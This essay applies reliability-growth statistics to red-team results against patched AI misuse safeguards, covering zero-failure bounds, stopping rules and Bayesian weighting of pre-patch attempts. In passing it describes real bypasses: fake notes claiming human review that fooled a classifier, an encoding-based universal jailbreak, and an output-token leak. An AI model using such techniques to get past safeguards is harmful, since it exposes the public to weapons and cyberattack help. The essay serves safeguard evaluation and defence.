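# Reliability growth models and red-team evidence across patched versions of an AI safeguard

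## What does a run of failed attacks prove, and what does a patch change?

Companies that release large language models use safeguards to try to stop the models from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Red teams look for ways past these safeguards on the developer's behalf, both before release and usually afterwards. Most of their attempts fail. When one succeeds, the developer changes the safeguards, and the red team then attacks a slightly different version.

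Thousands of failed attacks are evidence that a safeguard is hard to beat, but testers collected them before the patch, and the public will use the patched version. Anyone estimating how hard the patched version is to beat first has to decide how much weight to give the earlier attacks. Engineers had the same problem with machines and software that they repeatedly tested and repaired. They developed reliability growth models (statistical descriptions of how a failure rate falls as testing and repair go on) partly to deal with it.

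### Safeguards, bypasses and patches

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers stack several of them. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), access controls, safety training of the model itself, and offline monitoring. Here, "the safeguard" means the whole stack, because an attacker has to get past all of it and a fault in any part can let harmful output through. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered testers up to $15,000 to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team traced one apparently complete success to a deployment error: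 the classifier had correctly flagged the output, but testers kept receiving up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) afterward, so the safeguard as a whole failed.

An attempt is one trial of the safeguard, and a bypass is an attempt that gets past it. A narrow bypass unlocks a single behaviour. A universal jailbreak, as Sharma and colleagues define it, is a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguard on the vast majority of queries in a domain, so the attacker in effect has the model without a safeguard. Anyone counting bypasses has to decide which kind to count and keep to that definition. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic safeguard that went through 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers did find narrower ones. Whether that record includes any failures therefore depends on whether narrow bypasses count.

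A patch is a change that the developer makes in response to a bypass, and it produces a new version of the safeguard. Some patches are small. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers who got past a classifier by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the text, a vulnerability Anthropic then fixed. The same testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them, and Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. Both changes count as patches here, though they differ in how much of the old safeguard survives.

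### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success. This is the bypass rate. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* of them all fail is

$$P(\text{no bypass in } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-p)^n$$

With a bypass rate of 1%, a run of 100 failed attacks is common, happening about 37% of the time. A run of 300 happens about 5% of the time, so a tester who has seen 300 failures and no success has some reason to doubt that the rate is as high as 1%.

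The zero-failure bound turns this reasoning into a formula. It is the highest *p* at which the clean run still had a 5% chance of happening. Set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. The 3 is for 95% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the exact figure for a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, which had to be shown with 99% confidence to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. That takes 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. At 95% confidence, it takes 2,995. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen at most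 one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

A run of failed attacks can prove little. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an older example about a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients per 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts, so the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. On this evidence alone, the new agent could be much worse. Safeguard developers make a similar allowance when they write carefully. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, but also calls it likely that universal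 jailbreaks will eventually be found.

The bound assumes that attempts are independent (the outcome of one does not change the odds of another), that the bypass rate stays constant over the run, and that the testing resembles real attacks. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which cases arise with the same probabilities as in actual use.

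Red-teaming fits none of these assumptions well. A tester who rewords one prompt forty times has not made forty independent attempts. Success rates also differ between kinds of attacker. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 385. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood all 1,500 attacks. For those two, three divided by 1,500 gives an upper bound of 0.20% on the success rate of attacks drawn from FAR.AI's own mixture of publicly documented techniques. The bound does not cover an attacker with a private technique.

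*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a bounty programme in which testers sent 569,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's safeguard. They found five serious weaknesses, but no single jailbreak that answered every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Counting only such jailbreaks, the formula gives an upper bound of about five per million queries. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their findings are consistent with the bound, because the *p* in the formula is the rate for the sort of queries that bounty testers send.

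### One record and three answers

A hypothetical example shows the problem with patches. Suppose all three assumptions hold for each version separately. A red team attacks version 1 of a safeguard 3,000 times, and only the last attempt succeeds. The developer patches the safeguard, and the red team attacks version 2 another 1,500 times without a bypass. The developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the bypass rate is below 0.1%.

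Restarting means only the attempts on version 2 count. All 1,500 of them failed, so the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.20%, which is twice the target.

Pooling counts the attempts on both versions in full, as if they were all made on one safeguard. The combined record is one bypass in 4,500 attempts. The Rule of Three no longer applies, but the same reasoning still gives an upper bound, which is the highest *p* at which 4,500 attempts would have a 5% chance of producing one bypass or none.

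$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 4.74/*n*, which for 4,500 attempts comes to 0.105%. That just misses. (Strictly, the formula is for a test whose length somebody fixed beforehand, and nobody did so here. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely does not need that condition, and it also gives 0.105%.)

A more generous way to pool the data is to delete the one bypass, on the grounds that the developer has fixed the weakness behind it and it shouldn't count against version 2. That leaves 4,499 attempts with no successes, which lowers the bound to 0.067%, well within the target.

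| Rule | Attempts counted | Bypasses counted | Bound at 95% confidence | Further failed attempts needed on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 1,500 | 0 | 0.20% | 1,495 |
| Pooling, bypass counted | 4,500 | 1 | 0.105% | about 240 |
| Pooling, bypass deleted | 4,499 | 0 | 0.067% | none |

Only the deletion meets the target, but it misrepresents the record of version 1. If the red team had stopped after 2,999 failed attempts, version 1 would have had a zero-failure record and met the target with four attempts to spare. The run instead ended in a bypass, so the probability of the full record is (1 − *p*)^2999 × *p*, where *p* is the bypass rate. Deleting the bypass drops the final factor, *p*, which makes zero the best-fitting bypass rate even though the bypass shows that the rate can't be zero.

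The error grows with repetition. Suppose a safeguard has a true bypass rate of 1% and the developer's patches have no effect. In roughly 3,025 attempts, the red team will find about 30 bypasses. After each one, the developer announces a patch and removes the bypass from the count. That leaves 2,995 failed attempts and a claimed bypass rate below 0.1%, less than a tenth of the true rate. Any safeguard would pass this test if the red team made enough attempts.

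### What the patch may have done

Useless patches are an extreme case, and the developer in the example would reasonably object that a real patch does something, but it is hard to know what. Littlewood and Wright list the possibilities for reactor software. A repair may remove part of the failure rate, but nobody knows how large a part, and the evidence they cite suggests that single faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to that rate. A repair may also fail to remove the fault, or it may introduce a new one, which could make the software worse by any amount.

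In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguard should have kept it from identifying. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That result is good evidence about the technique, but it is not an estimate of the bypass rate, which also depends on every other technique. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so the patch changed how the safeguard treats requests unrelated to the report. Retraining could presumably also make a classifier more lenient on some requests, and the attacks that failed against the old classifier would not reveal this unless somebody ran them again on the new one.

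Even a perfect patch may barely lower the bypass rate. Suppose the 1% bypass rate above came from 10,000 separate weaknesses, each letting through one attempt in a million. Thirty flawless patches would then lower the rate only to 0.997%. If the 1% came from a single weakness, one patch would lower it to zero. The red team couldn't tell from the first bypass which case it was in. There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some weakness always remains. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. The proof shows only that such a prompt exists, not how often attackers would find one. It would hold even if no attacker found one in a million tries.

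The 1,500 failed attempts on version 2 also don't prove that the patch helped or that version 2 meets the target. If version 1 had a true bypass rate of 0.05% and the patch changed nothing, version 2 would still block all 1,500 attempts about 47% of the time. If the patch instead tripled the rate to 0.15%, well above the target, version 2 would still block them all about 10% of the time.

Restarting and pooling are two extreme ways of handling this ignorance, since restarting treats the versions as unrelated and pooling treats them as identical. Littlewood and Wright proposed stopping rules that keep the earlier failure in the count and use it to set the length of the next test. Discounting gives the old attempts partial weight, but the analyst still has to justify the fraction. An analyst can also argue that the new version's bypass rate is no higher than the old one's, and let the confidence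 in that no-worse claim determine how much the old attempts contribute. Another option is to fit a growth curve, such as the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model, to the whole sequence of bypasses and patches and take the current rate from the end of the curve. Or the analyst can estimate a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction of a weakness's bypass rate that its patch removes, and adjust the old record by that amount.

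## Should the test count restart at zero after a patch?

The argument for restarting is that a patched system is a different system, which nobody has tested yet. The patch may have introduced a fault that the earlier trials could not have revealed. But restarting can be the more lenient choice, even though it discards evidence in the system's favour, because it also discards the failure. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that losing the failure can matter more than losing the successes.

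### The reactor test

One of the two had taken part in the discussions about the reactor's shutdown software. The licence rested on qualitative arguments, but the utility also offered the regulator a statistical demonstration. The target was fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that should make the reactor shut down. This was a modest target because the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple backup system with no software. The utility owned a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and the software had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that it met the target.

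The discussions then turned to what should happen if the system failed on a test demand. Statistically, the utility could have left the fault in place and continued testing, since one failure in 6,636 demands supports the same claim at the same confidence. But the regulator would not accept a system with a known fault, whatever the statistics, so the utility would have to repair it. The regulator would then count only the failure-free demands since the repair. Developers of AI safeguards similarly patch a bypass because they know about it, even if the bypass rate was already acceptable.

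Littlewood and Wright thought the regulator was ignoring bad news. A failure early in the test may point to poor production practices or an overly complex design, and repairing one fault fixes neither. They argue that some of the evidence would carry over even if the utility scrapped the system and built another, because the same team would probably build it, and their first failure is a reason to doubt their competence or to think the problem is hard.

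### Keeping the failure in the count

Their alternative is a four-step Bayesian calculation that starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure probability *p* and updates that distribution as results come in.

They first assume that demands are independent and that each fails with probability *p*. The chance of *r* failures in *n* demands is then binomial:

$$P(r \mid n, p) = \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r}$$

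Next they choose a prior, the distribution for *p* before any testing. They represent ignorance with the uniform prior, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Beta distributions have densities proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and the uniform prior is the one with $a = b = 1$.

Multiplying the prior by the binomial probability gives the posterior, the distribution for *p* once the results are in. The Beta family is convenient here because the posterior belongs to it too. Each failure adds one to *a* and each success adds one to *b*:

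$$p \mid r, n \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(1+r,\; 1+n-r)$$

Finally, they look for the smallest number of demands that puts at least 99% of the posterior below 0.001. With no failures, the share of the posterior above 0.001 is $0.999^{\,n+1}$, which falls to 1% at *n* = 4,602. With one failure in *N* demands, the condition becomes

$$0.999^{\,N+1} + (N+1)(0.001)(0.999)^{N} \le 0.01$$

and the smallest solution is 6,635. Two failures raise the total to 8,402 and nine raise it to 18,778. Each of these totals is exactly one less than the figure from the ordinary confidence-bound calculation, so a reader who distrusts uniform priors can reach nearly the same answer without one.

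Only the totals matter, so the length of the next test is easy to work out. If the system fails on demand 1,000, the utility repairs it and then needs another 5,635 failure-free demands, about a thousand more than the original test required. If it fails on demand 4,602, the very last one, it needs only 2,033. The two effects balance when the failure comes on demand 2,033, after which the next test is again 4,602 long. (The paper also works through a failure on demand 1,200 and gives the next test as 5,335 demands. This is a slip in subtraction, and the figure should be 5,435.)

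Restarting the count would require 4,602 failure-free demands no matter when the failure occurred, which is too few after an early failure. Suppose the system fails on demand 1,000, and the repaired version then passes a fresh test of 4,602 demands. The full record is one failure in 5,602 demands, which on the same model gives 97.6% confidence in the target instead of 99%. If the failure came on the first demand, the confidence is only 94.4%, so the chance that the system misses its target is more than five times what the regulator meant to allow.

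Restarting the count also restores the uniform prior after every repair. Under that prior, the expected failure probability is 50%, which nobody would believe of a system that had just handled 4,601 demands correctly and had one fault repaired.

### A rule about future demands

Under the rule above, which can be called the bound rule, a failure on the last demand cuts the next test by more than half, so a system that has just failed faces an easier test than before. Littlewood and Wright thought this was wrong and traced it to the wording of the target. Being 99% sure that *p* is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the bound is the same whether that 1% sits just above 0.001 or close to 1. Anyone who relies on the system will want to know how likely it is to work for the next year, which depends on the whole distribution of *p*.

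So they proposed a second target, a required probability of getting through the next *m* demands without a failure. With a uniform prior and *n* failure-free demands, that probability is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 4,602 failure-free demands, the system has a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 and an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000. With one failure in *N* demands, the probability becomes

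$$\frac{N}{N+m} \times \frac{N+1}{N+m+1}$$

This is almost the square of the earlier fraction, so *N* has to roughly double to bring the probability back to the target. Under the bound rule, one failure in 6,635 demands supports the same 99% bound as the clean run of 4,602. But the system with the failure has about a 76% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, compared with 82% for the system with the clean run.

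For a target of surviving the next 46 demands, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Even in the mildest case, where the failure comes on demand 4,602, the next test has 4,627 demands, slightly more than the first. A longer horizon makes the next test longer still, at least 5,079 demands for a target of surviving the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright prove that the next test is always longer than the original for any horizon of more than one demand, and they recommend this survival rule for safety-critical systems.

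| Failure on demand | Next test if the count restarts | Next test, bound rule | Next test, survival rule (46 demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the survival rule, successes from before the repair can shorten the next test from 9,228 demands to as few as 4,627, but never to fewer than a fresh test would require.

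### The safeguard with one bypass

In the hypothetical example, the red team got past version 1 on attempt 3,000 and then failed 1,500 times against version 2. The developer wants 95% confidence in a bypass rate below 0.1%.

Here the bound rule is equivalent to pooling attempts across versions and counting the bypass. It requires about 4,740 attempts in all, so version 2 needs about 240 more, compared with 1,495 more under a restart. The bound rule is easier to meet here because the bypass came late. Had it come on attempt 300, the rule would require about 4,440 failed attempts on version 2, while a restart would still require 2,995. For this target, the two rules require the same number of attempts on version 2 if the bypass comes at around attempt 1,750.

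The survival rule is stricter. If a clean record still needs 2,995 attempts, which gives a chance of just over 95% that the next 157 attempts all fail, a record with one bypass needs roughly 6,070. Version 2 would be about 1,570 attempts short, slightly worse than under a restart.

All of this assumes that attempts arrive in random order, but red teams don't usually work that way. They may try their best technique first, or spend a week on one family of attacks before moving to another. The reactor testers had a milder version of this problem because, for convenience, they ran their demands in batches, one for each type of accident, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant. Littlewood and Wright point out that a failure's position in such a sequence is meaningless, so the testers have to finish the whole planned set before counting failures. Under the bound rule, a system with one failure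 in its 4,602 demands then needs 2,033 more, and if one of those also fails, it needs another 1,767. A red team that works through its attacks by category could likewise fix its list in advance and finish it even after a bypass.

### Repeating the test until it passes

Restarting the count also lets the developer keep trying until the system passes. Littlewood and Wright note that a system will eventually pass a test of 4,603 demands if the testers repeat it often enough, whatever its true failure probability and even if nobody repairs anything.

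How long a safeguard takes to pass depends on its true bypass rate. Suppose that rate is 0.2%, twice the target, and the patches do nothing. The safeguard has about one chance in 400 of getting through 2,995 attempts without a bypass. If the developer restarts the count after every bypass, the safeguard will pass after an average of about 200,000 attempts and 400 bypasses. That many tests would be impractical for a reactor but is feasible for a language model, since Anthropic's bounty programme alone collected 569,000 queries. A developer who reported only the final clean run would be presenting a lucky result as evidence that the safeguard met the target.

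The bound rule largely prevents this. Each further bypass raises the required total by more than 1,000 attempts, but a safeguard with a bypass rate of 0.2% lets one through every 500 attempts on average. It therefore falls further behind as the test goes on, and its chance of ever passing is about 0.3%. Littlewood and Wright accept that testing may never end under their rules, because the system may never become acceptable.

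The same arithmetic is unfair to a developer whose patches work. If the 400 patches had removed nearly all of the risk, the bound rule would still count all 400 bypasses and require more than 230,000 further attempts without a bypass. Restarting the count would require 2,995. After a long history of repairs, the choice between these rules therefore depends mostly on whether the repairs worked, which neither rule measures.

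### What if the repair helped, or did harm?

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that giving no credit for repairs is pessimistic. They argue that it is the only safe assumption without hard evidence, because even a perfect repair may barely improve reliability.

This is least convincing after an early failure, which is where their rules add the most testing. Littlewood and Strigini observe that statistical testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures before it finds the rare ones. A fault that shows up on demand 10 therefore probably caused frequent failures, and removing it probably helped a good deal. An early failure suggests both that the original system was poor and that the repair reduced risk more than usual, but the model includes only the first. Testers could account for the second by estimating how much risk the repair removed, but they would need evidence beyond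 the count of failures.

The possibility that a repair introduces a new fault is more serious, and worry about this was also the original reason for restarting the count. The model assumes that *p* stays the same after every repair. This holds if a repair doesn't work, but not if it introduces a new fault and so raises *p*. Littlewood and Wright concede this and say that their model is not conservative enough as a result. They thought it worth trying to build a model that allowed for bad repairs, but expected it to be hard and did not attempt it.

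Under the bound rule, a system can pass with a shorter test after a repair, even if the repair made it worse. After a failure on demand 4,602, the repaired reactor system has to handle only 2,033 demands. If the repair had introduced a new fault that brought the failure probability to exactly 0.001, the system would still pass about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for a full test of 4,602. Similarly, version 2 of the safeguard needs about 1,740 failed attempts in total under the bound rule. If the patch had raised the bypass rate to 0.15%, version 2 would pass about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% under a restart. A developer who wants to use the bound rule after a late bypass therefore also needs a no-worse claim, supported by separate evidence that the patch did not increase the bypass rate.

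The survival rule is much easier to justify, although Littlewood and Wright do not make this argument for it. It always requires at least as many clean trials on the repaired version as a fresh test would, and the earlier failure adds to that number. Whatever the repair did, the rule therefore protects as well as a restart would, while still counting the failure. Its drawback is that a long clean record before the patch helps the developer only by reducing the penalty for the failure.

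### What nuclear regulators require after a change

Regulators have dealt with modified software for decades, and their published rules concern the quality of the change more than the number of trials. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out positions shared by eleven regulators and technical support organisations from Europe, Canada, South Korea and China. It uses "shall" where the members agreed unanimously and "should" where most of them agreed. The positions cover the most critical reactor systems, and the document states that they still apply when a nuclear plant considers using artificial intelligence.

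The text requires developers to make any change "at least to the same standards as the original implementation". For safety systems, "no distinction shall be drawn between major and minor software changes", because a badly made small change could also affect safety. If engineers find during site testing that they made a change wrongly, they must treat the correction as a new change and repeat the whole procedure. They must also ask why nobody found the original fault earlier, and deal with any general problem this reveals. Applied to an AI safeguard, these rules would not let a developer skip the procedure for a classifier update just because the update was small.

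The amount of retesting depends on an impact analysis, in which the people making the change list every part of the software that it affects. The testers may then use that list to choose regression tests, which check that functions that worked before still work. For platforms (general-purpose hardware and software on which engineers build particular systems), the analysis determines "the extent to which the platform needs requalifying". This approach falls between restarting and pooling, because earlier evidence about a part of the software can still count if somebody shows that the change did not affect that part. Such a demonstration is feasible for reactor software, which the same document requires to be modular and easy to analyse. It would be much harder for a retrained classifier, because retraining can alter the response to any input.

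*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, comes closer to restarting the count. It describes "confidence-building measures", which are independent checks on a finished system and may include statistical testing. Licensees should apply these only to the final delivered product, after the manufacturer has completed its own checks, though they may argue for starting somewhat earlier. If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the remedy "must go further than error correction". The licensee has to re-examine how the manufacturer produced the software, to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere. It then has to carry out "a sufficient repetition" of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works.

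The guide thus treats the faults as evidence about the production process, much as Littlewood and Wright did. It also calls for the corrected version to be tested again, as the regulator in their story wanted. The word "sufficient" leaves the amount of testing to judgement, and it can be large. According to the guide, demonstrating a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, at 99% confidence, takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If the system failed on the last of them, a restart would require another 46,000 tests, while the bound rule would require about 20,000 more.

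## How much weight can trials on the old version keep?

A patched safeguard usually differs from the old version without being an entirely new system. It therefore seems sensible to give the old trials a weight between zero (restarting) and full (pooling), but it is hard to justify any particular weight.

### A fixed discount

The simplest method lets the analyst pick a fraction. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described it in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000), for studies that borrow data from earlier studies. It works on the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded results at each possible value of the unknown rate *p*. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the likelihood of the new data and by a prior. For $r_0$ bypasses in $n_0$ old attempts and $r$ bypasses in $n$ new ones, the posterior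 is proportional to

$$\left[p^{r_0}(1-p)^{n_0-r_0}\right]^{w} \times p^{r}(1-p)^{n-r} \times \text{prior}(p)$$

The power multiplies both exponents in the bracket, so the old record counts as $w r_0$ bypasses in $w n_0$ attempts. In the running example, the red team got past version 1 once in 3,000 attempts and failed all 1,500 times against version 2. A weight of one half turns the old record into half a bypass in 1,500 attempts. With a uniform prior, the 95% bound for version 2 is then about 0.13%, compared with 0.20% for a restart and 0.105% for pooling. If the developer deletes the bypass before halving the record, the bound falls to 0.0998% and just meets the target, but this is as misleading as deleting it was under pooling.

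The discount reduces attempts and bypasses by the same factor, so the rate in the old record stays at one bypass per 3,000 attempts at every weight. Choosing a low weight therefore means doubting that the old record is relevant, without assuming that the patch made the safeguard stronger or weaker.

Giving the old trials a low weight can be the less cautious choice. If the bypass had come on attempt 300, the bound for version 2 would be 0.26% at full weight, 0.24% at half weight and 0.20% at zero. Developers gain by calling the old record relevant when it is good and irrelevant when it is bad, so somebody should set the weight before the results come in.

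Ibrahim and Chen also allow the analyst to treat *w* as unknown and estimate it from the data. With so few bypasses, the data reveal little about *w*, because version 2 could plausibly block all 1,500 attempts whether the patch changed nothing or did harm. The analyst therefore has to justify the weight on grounds other than the two counts.

### Versions as members of a family

A hierarchical model derives the weight from an assumption about how versions are related. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, built one for software products from the same development team. It treats each product's failure probability as a random draw from a distribution shared by the whole family. That distribution is unknown, so the analyst puts a prior on its shape. The analyst can then use tests of old products to learn about the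 family, and therefore about the new product.

They considered a case where three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. Under one fairly uninformative prior, a new product starts with a 6% chance of surviving 10 million demands. The three clean records raise this to 75%. A clean record of 10 million demands on the new product alone would raise it to 96%, and both kinds of evidence together give 99%. Varying that prior barely changed the 75%, and they conjectured that with *k* − 1 clean predecessors the figure tends to (*k* − 1)/*k*. If the conjecture is right, a single clean predecessor would give only a 50% chance, however long its record.

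In this model, the number of earlier products limits how useful the old evidence is. Three long records provide a lot of information about three products but much less about how widely products in the family differ. In a variant where the analyst already knew the family distribution almost exactly, the old records added nothing, and the chance of survival was 87% with or without them. The model suggests that a safeguard developer with 500,000 attempts on one old version would have learned more about the next version by testing ten earlier versions moderately.

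The model treats products as "similar" when the analyst has no preference about which will prove more reliable. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, stress that such an analyst need not expect the products to be equally reliable, and that they assume no upward trend in reliability from one product to the next. These assumptions don't suit a patch very well. A patched safeguard usually keeps most of the old one, including most of its undiscovered weaknesses, so its bypass rate is tied to the old rate much more tightly than the rates of two products from the same family would be to each other. The developer also isn't indifferent between the two versions, because they made the patch to improve the safeguard.

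### Assuming that each version improves on the last

Models with ordered stages assume in advance that reliability will improve, or at least not fall, as development proceeds. Richard Barlow and Ernest Scheuer, in *Reliability Growth During a Development Testing Program* (1966), separated failures whose cause engineers could find and fix from failures inherent in the design. They assumed that the probability of a fixable failure never rises from one stage to the next, and estimated the best-fitting probabilities under that constraint. Adrian Smith gave a Bayesian version in *A Bayesian Note on Reliability Growth During a Development Testing Program* (1977). Under his prior, all sequences of rising reliability are equally likely and all others are impossible.

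In the running example, Smith's prior gives a 95% bound of about 0.088% for version 2, so the developer meets the target without another attempt. Pooling with the bypass counted just misses it. The extra credit comes entirely from the prior, which rules out a harmful patch and treats removing nearly all of the risk as just as likely as removing almost none.

The assumption that a patch never raises the bypass rate is most misleading when it is false. If version 2 had let through five of its 1,500 attempts, its rate would have been 0.33%, ten times the rate on version 1. Barlow and Scheuer's method does not allow the rate to rise, so (if all the failures are of the fixable kind) it averages the two stages, which gives six bypasses in 4,500 attempts, or 0.13%. That is less than half the rate observed in version 2's own trials. The main reason to retest after a patch is to check whether it made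 the safeguard worse, and a developer who uses such a model has already assumed that it did not.

### Holding the no-worse claim with less than certainty

The obvious remedy is to treat "the patch did no harm" as a claim that may be wrong. Regulators already use such claims informally. Makers of new medical devices in the United States can get simplified approval by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, gave the idea a mathematical form. If the failure probabilities of the old and new systems are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the no-worse claim is

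$$P(p_B \le p_A) = c$$

where *c* is the assessor's confidence before testing the new system.

Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference because an ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a full joint distribution for the two failure probabilities, which nobody could honestly supply. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the worst result for the new system after the tests. In this paper, "worst" means the highest expected failure probability, which is also the chance of failure on the next demand.

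In their main example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. At least 89% of the assessor's belief must then lie where both statements are true, because the two doubts add up to at most 11%. In the worst case, this 89% sits at exactly 0.001 for both systems, since "no worse" permits the new system to be merely equal. The other 11% sits at some higher failure probability *z*. After *n* clean trials, the expected failure probability of the new system is

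$$\frac{0.11\,z(1-z)^n + 0.89\,(0.001)(0.999)^n}{0.11\,(1-z)^n + 0.89\,(0.999)^n}$$

and the method picks the *z* that makes this largest. A very high *z* does little harm once testing has started, because a system that bad would already have failed. The most damaging value is one that is bad but could plausibly have survived the tests. It is about 0.096 after 10 clean trials and 0.002 after 1,000.

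| Clean trials on the new system | Worst case, *c* = 0.9 | Worst case, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |

The last 10% of doubt about the change makes a tenfold difference before any testing but hardly matters after 1,000 clean trials. Neither column falls below 0.001, however many clean trials there are, because the assessor has not ruled out that the old system's failure probability is exactly 0.001 and the new system's is the same.

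To get below that floor, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system's failure probability was well below 0.001. For simple reactor software, the assessor may be able to claim some probability that the old system had no faults. If that probability is 50% and *c* is still 0.9, the worst case after 10,000 clean trials is 0.000037. A developer whose safeguard has just let through a bypass can't make this claim, because the old bypass rate was certainly not zero. The developer can still describe the old rate with a full distribution, and Littlewood and colleagues derive the worst case for that too.

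To apply their formula to the running example, we start with the distribution for version 1 that follows from a uniform prior and one bypass in 3,000 attempts, then add the 1,500 clean attempts on version 2.

| Confidence that the patch did no harm | Worst-case expected bypass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.045% |
| 90% | 0.056% |
| 80% | 0.066% |
| 50% | 0.105% |

These are expected rates, so they can't be compared directly with the target, which is a 95% bound. Pooling gives an expected rate of 0.044%, almost exactly the worst case for a developer who is certain that the patch did no harm, so in this example pooling is a fair summary for that developer. Restarting with a uniform prior gives 0.067%, so the old record stops being useful when confidence that the patch did no harm falls to about 80%. The comparison slightly favors restarting, because the uniform prior for version 2 is an assumption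 that nobody has defended.

### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one (*c* = 1), uses the distribution for the old system as the prior for the new one, and updates it on the new tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic, even though it gives no credit for improvement and so looks cautious.

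Partial improvements cause the problem. Suppose the old system might have failed once in 100 demands. Under the shortcut, the new system might fail that often too, but 10,000 clean trials all but eliminate that possibility and shift belief to much lower failure probabilities. The "no worse" assumption also allows for a new system that improved from one failure in 100 to one in 4,000. This system is harder to detect by testing than an unimproved one, because it has about an 8% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. Passing them therefore does not rule it out.

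One of their numerical examples describes the old system with a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 900, which has a mean of about 0.001. After 10,000 clean trials on the new system, the worst case moves all belief in failure probabilities above 0.000238 down to that value, and this affects roughly three quarters of the original distribution. The worst-case expectation is 1.38 × 10⁻⁴. The ordinary update gives 0.9/(0.9 + 900 + 10,000), or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the true expectation could be two thirds higher than the shortcut suggests. The gap widens as testing goes on:

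| Clean trials on the new system | Ordinary update (expected failures per million demands) | Worst case with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 26.3 |

In the safeguard example, the two answers nearly agree because there are only half as many new attempts as old ones. A developer who carries the old distribution forward and then tests the new version far more heavily than the old one would be off by a larger factor.

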